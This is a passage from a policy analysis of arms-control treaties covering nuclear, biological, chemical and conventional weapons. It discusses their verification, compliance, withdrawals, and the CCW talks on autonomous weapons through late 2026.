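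Several countries that could have built nuclear weapons also wanted to know who would protect them if they did not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not guarantee its members' protection. In 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to seek help from the Security Council for any member threatened with nuclear weapons, but each of the three could veto that help. American alliances probably mattered more. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all relied on American protection, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a secret weapons programme. Ukraine joined in 1994 and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, after Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, which is likely to make other governments trust such promises less.

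India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. India objected to the treaty's division of states into two classes. For years the main exporters refused to sell India reactors and fuel because it had stayed out. But in 2008 they made an exception for India, which gave it much of what members had joined to get. In Barrett's terms, the exception weakened the penalty that makes membership worthwhile.

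The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957, before the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a board of 35 governments runs the agency. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two years. If the board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose a penalty itself.

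At first, inspectors mainly counted the nuclear material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The agency then wrote an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. Most members have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors began work there in 1992, their samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspectors asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. Withdrawal takes three months, and it suspended the decision one day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the decision, arguing that it owed only one more day's notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The inspectors had noticed the discrepancy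 a decade before North Korea left, but other governments did not find a response that would keep it in the treaty without weapons.

Iran's case moved more slowly. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and the board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted sanctions in exchange for limits and closer inspections, and the agency's reports show that Iran complied at first. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped complying. By late 2026 the dispute was back at the Security Council. The agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, while Iran said war had made inspections impossible, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*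 (2026).

The same dispute was one reason the treaty's review conference failed in May 2026. After four weeks, 130 states had an eight-page draft that included the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward because he saw no consensus, which allowed him to say that no single state had blocked it.

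Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The United States had blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia the 2022 one over wording on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that it occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. That might produce more agreed documents, but a document that left out Iran's programme and the attacks on it would tell readers little about the treaty's condition, because these are the main current test of whether the treaty works.

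### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Diplomats in Geneva had long discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because they seemed easier to give up. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them on behalf of the United States, before there was any treaty. Officials regarded germs as slow and unpredictable weapons that added little to a nuclear arsenal. American research also risked showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined ban in March 1971, and by August the superpowers had submitted identical drafts.

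The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring biological weapons. It has no inspections, mainly because the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors and Western governments doubted that inspectors would find much, since a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. The United States had also already given up its own programme, so it had little to lose from a ban it could not check. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

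The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary states, broke it on an enormous scale. Its Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. The programme produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western intelligence learned the full extent of the programme only after two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

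Members responded by trying to add inspections. A group of experts began studying possible methods in 1991, and a second group worked on a binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. Under the chair's final draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of them and investigated suspicious outbreaks. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Since the group worked by consensus, the talks ended.

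Wasil and colleagues report two reasons for the American rejection. The ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The government also worried that inspectors would learn companies' commercial secrets. Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, as Coe and Vaynman's trade-off predicts where a weapon is easy to hide among valuable civilian work. The United States also had secrets of its own. Weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory, for defensive research.

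Supporters of the protocol, including America's European allies, replied that the alternative was no inspections at all. Repeated visits can expose a programme even if each one is unreliable. If visits had given a 5 percent chance each year of exposing Biopreparat, the chance over its 18 years would have been about 60 percent. Mahley would answer that a careful government would move its weapons work to an undeclared site, where the chance would be close to zero. But the government would then need separate buildings and staff, which cost money and leave more for satellites to detect and defectors to reveal. The protocol would probably have made a large programme like Biopreparat harder to run, but done little about a small one.

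Serious talks resumed only after a review conference set up a working group in 2022. Its mandate covers measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). The group was meant to finish in December 2025, but *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) reported that the group closed that month's session without a final report. It met again in February and August 2026.

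By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The paper also quotes a warning from the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Delegates were further from a deal than the percentage suggests, because they accept each paragraph only on the assumption that they will accept the whole. One disputed sentence can still undo the rest. On the first day of that session, several delegations refused in the formal meeting to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks.

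The draft would not introduce inspections either. It would create one body to review scientific developments and another to organise help for poorer members, and it would leave verification to another working group. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the text in recent sessions, while the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification and opposed letting outside donors such as the European Union pay into the aid fund. The oldest dispute is over exports. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse dangerous sales, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

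The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* contrasted the speech with more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Questions from American delegates in August 2026 suggest that the government may prefer the technology to a legal duty to accept it.

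The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, reminded delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). CBW Events doubts that, if the talks fail, members will agree at the 2027 review conference to pay for another four years of them. Some delegates have wondered whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no clause on scientific exchange for states to argue over.

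### Chemical weapons: industry, trade and short-notice inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took much longer to negotiate, largely because its drafters wanted inspections that would work. A working group of the Geneva forum began in 1980. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, which the Soviet Union rejected at first and accepted in 1987. By then the United States and its allies were worried about what inspectors might see at their own sites. The final text, which the forum completed in September 1992, lets a government cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter.

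Chemical companies helped to write these rules. Many ordinary products, including plastics, inks and pesticides, are made from chemicals that can also be used to make nerve gas, so a badly drafted treaty could have burdened thousands of factories. Industry representatives advised on which chemicals to list and in what quantities, and they publicly backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Some companies opened their plants for trial inspections. The companies wanted to protect their secrets, but also to avoid association with poison gas and to have a single set of export rules.

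The convention also penalises states that stay out. Members may not sell them the most dangerous chemicals, and since 2000 this ban has also covered a second list of chemicals with more commercial uses. Ratification by 65 states, not including the United States or Russia, brought the treaty into force in April 1997. American companies, warning of lost exports, lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, and it did so five days before the treaty took effect. This sequence resembles the tipping point in Barrett's trade example. But Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so the treaty did not require the United States to give up weapons it wanted to keep.

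The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its members elect a 41-member executive council, which has seats for each region and reserves some for the countries with the largest chemical industries. If one member suspects another, it can request a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues explain that inspectors can arrive on 12 hours' notice and that the suspect cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the council can stop them. Under a consensus rule, the suspect or any ally could block the inspection. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a retaliatory request, or the embarrassment of an inspection that found nothing.

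The convention's clearest achievement is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors watched as governments burned or neutralised them. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. It is hard to attribute all of this to the convention, since the United States had begun destroying its stock before the convention existed. But Russia had the largest stockpile and little money to destroy it, and the convention gave other governments a reason to help pay and a way to check that the weapons were destroyed.

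Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept some weapons and went on using sarin and chlorine. In 2017, Russia vetoed a proposal to renew the joint UN-OPCW investigation. The following year, OPCW members voted to let the organisation itself name those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. Russia's veto still protected Syria from Security Council penalties. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a new government promised to give up any remaining chemical weapons.

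A powerful member can also shield itself. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had already lost its seat on the council in an election, but *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil et al., 2024) reports that no official investigation followed and that the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". Individual governments have acted instead. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent Novichok, used against a former spy in England in 2018, and the poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

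### The nuclear ban treaty: stigma first

The biological and chemical conventions ban a weapon for everyone, while the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Governments frustrated by this arrangement held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear war would do to people, then took the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly mandated a conference to negotiate a binding ban, and the conference finished in 2017 after about four weeks of talks. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) forbids members to have, use, threaten to use or host nuclear weapons. The talks went quickly partly because the states with the most to lose were absent. Negotiators left most details of how an arsenal would be dismantled for later.

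By December 2026 the treaty had 101 signatories and parties combined, about half the world's states, according to a message by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons republished in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. Compliance is easy for the members, as it was in the imagined ban on beam weapons.

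Supporters accept that the treaty cannot disarm anyone directly. They expect it to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that banks stop financing their makers, voters in allied countries start to object, and the governments that have them eventually find them embarrassing. The history of chemical weapons offers some support for the idea that a ban can come first and disarmament later. Governments banned the use of gas in 1925 but did not sign a treaty to destroy their stocks until 1993. Supporters also point to landmines, which some governments stopped using or exporting without joining the ban.

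Critics reply that shame works only on governments that answer to public opinion, so it might weaken Britain or France without affecting Russia or North Korea. They also believe that nuclear deterrence has prevented wars between great powers, and that a rival treaty could draw effort away from the NPT. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day the rival treaty was adopted that they would never join it.

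The gas precedent is weaker than it looks, because armies had found substitutes for gas by the time they gave up their stocks. Scharre and Lamberth's evidence that military value outweighs horror also supports the critics. The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, reported little change among the nuclear powers. Its declaration rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" but expressed alarm that governments were relying on deterrence more and modernising their arsenals (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Nine years is a short time in which to judge a strategy that may need several decades, but so far the trend has been away from disarmament.

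The members have made more progress on helping victims of nuclear weapons and testing. They agreed to set up an international mechanism for this, although Arete News reports that they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

### Participation and compliance compared

The chemical convention has slightly more members than the biological convention, even though it requires strict inspections and the biological convention, which opened 21 years earlier, requires none. Wasil and colleagues counted 193 parties to the chemical convention and 187 to the biological convention in 2024, and Foreign Policy Blogs (2025) put the latter at nearly 190 a year later. Trade is a likely reason for the difference. A small country that stays out of the chemical convention may have trouble buying industrial chemicals, but it loses almost nothing by staying out of the biological one. The NPT offers access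 to reactors, and two superpowers also urged their allies to sign it.

The important holdouts stay out more because of regional rivalries than because of the terms of any one treaty. Israel is not a party to any of the three. Egypt belongs to the NPT but has linked its refusal to join the other two to Israel's position on nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan reject the NPT but belong to the other two. Better inspections or more aid would probably not bring in Israel or Egypt unless relations in the region changed first.

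Known violations are a poor guide to compliance, because inspectors find some violations that would otherwise stay hidden. The chemical convention has the longest public record of recent violations, but gas attacks leave victims and inspectors can investigate them. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea for several years of keeping biological weapons programmes, but no international body can determine whether that is true. CBW Events credits the biological convention with a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading widely, though Nixon's reasons for giving up these weapons suggest that many governments would not have wanted them anyway.

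Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, supports this. But inspectors were not the first to expose the most important secret programmes. An exile group revealed Iran's, a war revealed the extent of Iraq's, and defectors revealed the Soviet one. Inspectors could then confirm the accusation against Iran with evidence that other governments accepted, but nobody could do this for the Soviet laboratories.

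After that, the outcome depends mostly on the great powers. The IAEA and the OPCW have similar powers, and both refer serious cases to the Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 because no permanent member was willing to protect Iran with a veto. Russia was willing to protect Syria with one, although inspectors had stronger evidence there, including proof that chemical weapons had been used.

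## Lasers, landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons: one forum, different results

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) grew out of public anger at napalm and fragmentation bombs during the Vietnam War. Governments adopted it in Geneva in October 1980. To join, a state must accept at least two of its protocols, but it can choose which ones. The protocols now cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

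Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers, agreed only weak rules on landmines, failed to agree on cluster munitions, and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 without agreeing a treaty. The consensus rule applied in all four cases, so it alone cannot explain the different results. The comparison is rough, because the convention had only about fifty parties when the laser ban was agreed in 1995, and relations between the great powers were much better then.

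### Blinding lasers: a ban on a weapon few armies wanted

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held meetings of doctors, engineers and lawyers between 1989 and 1991. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several were developing portable lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight. By 1995, a Chinese state company was advertising such a weapon at arms fairs.

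The United States was the most important objector. Its officials feared that a ban would expose soldiers who used ordinary range-finders to war crimes charges. On 1 September 1995, after pressure from human rights groups, the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The CCW's first review conference opened in Vienna later that month and adopted the laser protocol on 13 October. The consensus rule was no great obstacle by then because the United States had already changed its policy.

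The rule did affect the wording. Some governments wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding as a method of war, whatever the device, but the protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It defines blindness as a lasting loss of vision to worse than 20/200, which is roughly the ability to see at 20 feet what a healthy eye sees at 200. It does not cover lasers that dazzle temporarily, lasers aimed at enemy sensors, or accidental blinding. It bans using and transferring the weapons, but not developing or stockpiling them.

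Campaigners often cite the protocol as proof that governments can ban a weapon before armies deploy it widely. Crootof considers it a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. Few commanders needed blinding lasers when they had bullets and shells, most people thought deliberate blinding needlessly cruel, and the ban let armies keep all the lasers they relied on. Autonomous weapons differ on each point. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades, armed forces expect newer systems to be very useful, and a person wounded by an autonomous weapon does not necessarily suffer more than someone shot by a soldier.

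Supporters of a treaty reply that blinding lasers did not look useless at the time. The US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people, but cancelled it in October 1995. Supporters also argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be as narrow as the laser protocol, for example by banning machines that target people but allowing guns that shoot down missiles. The second argument is more persuasive. The laser protocol is weak evidence that states would give up autonomous weapons in general, but better evidence that they might give up a particular kind that their armed forces can do without.

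### Landmines: from 14 supporters to 122 signatures

The conference that banned blinding lasers failed to agree on landmines. Mines left from wars in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, and the CCW's original protocol on mines did not apply to civil wars. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and France asked for a review of the CCW in 1993.

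In Vienna in 1995, only 14 states favoured a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. Some governments also objected to tighter rules that stopped short of a ban. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not want to replace their old mines quickly, and the United States wanted to keep mines that destroy themselves after a set time. Two more sessions in Geneva led to an amended protocol in May 1996.

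The amended protocol applies to civil wars and requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. It allows long-lasting mines only in marked and guarded areas. At least 90 percent of the others must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand of those laid still works after 120 days. States could delay some of the requirements for nine years.

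Governments that wanted a full ban went ahead on their own. In October 1996 Canada hosted them at a meeting in Ottawa, with 50 participants and 24 observers. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty in December 1997. Austria had already begun drafting one. Only governments that endorsed the goal of a ban could take full part in the final conference in Oslo, and the rest could attend only as observers.

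The United States joined the talks late and asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea and the right to delay some obligations for nine years. The other delegations could have outvoted the United States with a two-thirds majority, but it withdrew its proposals on 17 September 1997, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day without a vote.

In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It forbids members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their mined land, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

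The rise from 14 supporters to 122 signatories in two years overstates how persuasive the process was. The first figure counts supporters at a Vienna conference of a convention with about fifty parties, while any state could sign the treaty. Many of the new supporters had not attended the conference. But others, including France and Britain, had produced and exported mines and had to change their policies.

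### Cluster munitions: an outside treaty and a failed protocol

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some do not explode on landing and can kill people years later. Sweden and several other countries proposed a ban as early as 1974, but the CCW's founders left these weapons out. States returned to the subject after Israel fired millions of the small bombs into southern Lebanon in 2006. At the CCW's review conference that November, the United States, Russia and China were among the states that would not accept a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

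Norway then announced it would hold its own talks. Wan and colleagues name four differences between this Oslo process and the CCW: states committed to a shared goal beforehand, they had a two-year deadline, they could vote, and civil society groups took part. In February 2007, 46 states promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. A conference in Dublin adopted the treaty in May 2008, again without a vote, and 94 states signed it that December.

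The treaty's supporters still had to compromise with one another. Apart from the exceptions in the definition, the most disputed article lets members take part in military operations with non-members that may use cluster munitions, because NATO countries wanted to keep fighting alongside the United States. The great powers therefore still had influence through their allies, even though they were left out of the talks.

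The CCW's members also kept talking, and in November 2007, nine months after the first Oslo meeting, they agreed to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions, which they had refused to do a year earlier. Competition from Norway seems the best explanation for the change. By 2011 they had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States supported it and said it would have to give up a large part of its stock.

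About fifty states rejected the draft, led by members of the new treaty such as Norway, Austria and Mexico. They argued that it would make weapons they had just banned acceptable again. The consensus rule prevented a majority from imposing a weaker text, which helped the supporters of a strict ban. But it also meant that the states with the largest stocks faced no new legal limits.

### Who joined, and what happened outside the treaties

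108 states signed the cluster munitions treaty, and about a dozen of them (roughly 11 percent) have not ratified it. Wan and colleagues give 111 signatures, but that is roughly the number of parties, which includes states that joined later by accession. The landmine treaty has about 160 parties after recent withdrawals. All 133 of its signatories eventually ratified it, the last being the Marshall Islands in 2025.

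| | Laser protocol (CCW) | Amended mine protocol (CCW) | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted** | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 2008 |
| **Approximate number of parties** | 110 | 105 | 160 | 110 |
| **United States, Russia and China** | All three are parties | All three are parties | None is a party | None is a party |
| **Do members give up the weapon?** | They may not use or transfer it | No, they accept limits | Yes | Yes, apart from types outside the definition |

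Supporters of the two outside treaties expected them to influence non-members as well, and there is some evidence that they did. Members destroyed more than 50 million landmines, and the legal trade in new ones almost disappeared. The United States, which had already stopped exporting mines in 1992, has used almost none since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2016 the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, Textron, announced that it would stop making them, after orders fell and some investors began to avoid companies that made them.

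The war in Ukraine has since shown the limits of this restraint. Russia has laid mines across large parts of the country, and Wan and colleagues note that both sides have openly used cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine was a party to the landmine treaty. Wan and colleagues still argue that the cluster munitions treaty does real damage to the reputation of states that use the weapon. The American government hesitated for months and had to defend its decision to allies, but it accepted that damage when it thought the weapon would help to hold a front line.

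### Leaving under threat

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its parliament voted to do so in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia, which was not a party, was using these weapons in Ukraine, and that Lithuania's army needed every effective means of defence.

Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Finland announced on 1 April that it also planned to leave. All five governments cited the growing military threat from Russia.

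| Country | Gave notice | Left the landmine treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No state had left the landmine treaty before these five, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus. Threat clearly mattered, but it cannot fully explain their exit, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The timing also raises doubt, because the five did not act until three years after Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

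These countries may have left partly because they had wanted mines more in the first place. Finland and Poland became parties only in 2012, long after most of Europe, and Finland had relied on mines to defend its long eastern border. States that give up the most under a treaty are likely to join late and leave early. Norway had hosted the final talks on the landmine treaty and started the talks on cluster munitions, so leaving would have hurt its reputation more.

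The governments also moved as a group. A country that left in 2023 would have faced the criticism alone, whereas four ministers acting together could share it, and Finland followed within two weeks. This resembles Barrett's coordination game in reverse, with each departure making the next one easier. The effect has been limited so far, because the five countries were about 3 percent of the membership and no larger group has followed.

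The treaty's rules gave them a further reason to hurry. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but not while the state is at war. A government that waits until an attack has begun is therefore bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to keep members from abandoning the ban during a war, but the clause also encourages governments that fear an attack to leave in peacetime. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

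The five countries remain parties to the CCW's amended mine protocol. They may now buy and lay anti-personnel mines, but must still make them detectable and mark and guard the fields where they lay long-lasting ones. They left a stricter treaty when they felt threatened but stayed in this weaker one, partly because it requires so little of them.

### Autonomous weapons: ten years of discussion, then a text

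Campaign groups launched Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and a month later a UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, called for a halt to developing autonomous weapons. In November, CCW members agreed to discuss them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, when the members set up a group of governmental experts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

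The first serious attempt to move to negotiations failed at the December 2021 review conference. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. Felix Baumann, the Swiss ambassador, warned that "the pace of technological development risks overtaking our deliberations" (Cyprus Mail, 2021).

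In 2023 the members gave the experts the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). A government could accept this wording without agreeing that the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments. The group met for 30 days over three years, with informal talks in between.

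The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 in the final session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Twenty-six states joined in March 2026 and four more in the final session. Seventy of the 76 were CCW members, just over half of all parties to the convention.

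Because they needed consensus, the experts then shortened the text at the insistence of the United States, Russia and others. They adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the cuts removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The text also now refers only to international humanitarian law, not to international law as a whole. Austria's delegate complained the following week that a few delegations had brought many of the changes "at last minute".

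Much remained, however. The members agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. Disputes over the definition had held up everything else for years. They accepted that armed forces need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law, that states must reduce the risks of these weapons at various stages of their life, and that machines cannot take over human responsibility. They also kept the outline of a system that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others. The ICRC regretted that the report mostly recalls general principles and gives little practical guidance to those who build and use the weapons.

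### What the governments want

A week after the experts finished, delegates met to prepare for the November review conference. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records their positions.

Russia called the CCW the best place to discuss autonomous weapons and called talks elsewhere "counterproductive". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, thought each state should decide for itself how humans control its weapons, and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

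The United States has long argued that these weapons could also spare civilians, for instance by aiming more precisely. *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a US statement to the experts, treats obtaining such benefits as one of the main challenges. In September 2026 the American delegation praised the experts' report but asked for more time, proposing a mandate of several years with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Any serious treaty would require some of this work, but it would also let the United States postpone a decision on whether to have a treaty.

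China's statement supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a new mandate that everyone could accept. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper it proposed banning only weapons that meet several criteria, including that nobody can switch them off and that they can develop by themselves beyond what humans expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban without giving up much.

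India wanted more time for discussion and warned against "stigmatization" of new technologies. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand instead asked for a mandate to negotiate. Panama suggested that if the members only renewed the old mandate, the group should meet for no more than five days. The ICRC's delegate used a dozen synonyms for "finished" to argue that the experts had nothing left to do under that mandate.

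Some governments fit neither camp. France was willing to negotiate an instrument but would accept a different mandate if others objected. Switzerland wanted a treaty but could imagine combining binding rules with political commitments. South Africa wanted negotiations too, but only inside the CCW.

### The November compromise

The review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran past midnight on the last day. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough.

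The experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The members settled on that word because some governments objected to "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni expects the work to settle which weapons the law of war already forbids and which it allows under certain rules. The experts will then recommend whether the text should be a binding protocol or something weaker.

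The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a "significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair. For the first time, the CCW's members have told a group to write an instrument on these weapons rather than just elements of one. But the members will decide on its legal force by consensus, so any government that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028, and will have had two more years to build the weapons.

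### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and diplomats give very different figures for the support behind a treaty, because they count different things.

| States | What they did | Who published the count |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Voted for a UN General Assembly resolution in 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| 130 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point | Automated Decision Research |
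| 98 | Supported a binding instrument or were open to one, by the middle of the November conference | Stop Killer Robots |
| 76 | Were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, by September 2026 | Automated Decision Research |

Automated Decision Research belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so all these counts come from people who want a treaty. They publish the names of the states, which makes the figures easy to check, but they also decide which statements qualify. The title of Stop Killer Robots' announcement refers to 98 states that "support" a binding instrument, while Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" one, which is a weaker position. Some of the 76 states counted as ready to negotiate had also not explicitly backed a treaty.

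The General Assembly's votes look more impressive but commit governments to less. Its disarmament committee first adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, with 164 votes in favour. Stop Killer Robots reported 161 votes for a second resolution in 2024, and a third won 156 in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the figure for 2026. Support has been high from the start but has not grown.

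In these resolutions, the UN General Assembly asks for reports, consultations and progress in Geneva. The closest it came to demanding a treaty was in 2025, when it called on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Even so, the United States voted against the third resolution after voting for the first two, and Russia opposed all three. A majority in the Assembly could open treaty talks without them, as it did for the nuclear ban, but it has not yet tried.

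Counts of supporters also don't show how unevenly governments take part. Only 49 countries spoke at the experts' meeting in March 2026, for themselves or for a group, according to Automated Decision Research. Of the 26 most active, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Opponents therefore make up a larger share of the states that do the detailed work than of those that vote in New York.

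### Stay in the CCW or leave it?

Most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons would prefer to negotiate it in the CCW. They disagree about what to do if the United States and Russia never consent.

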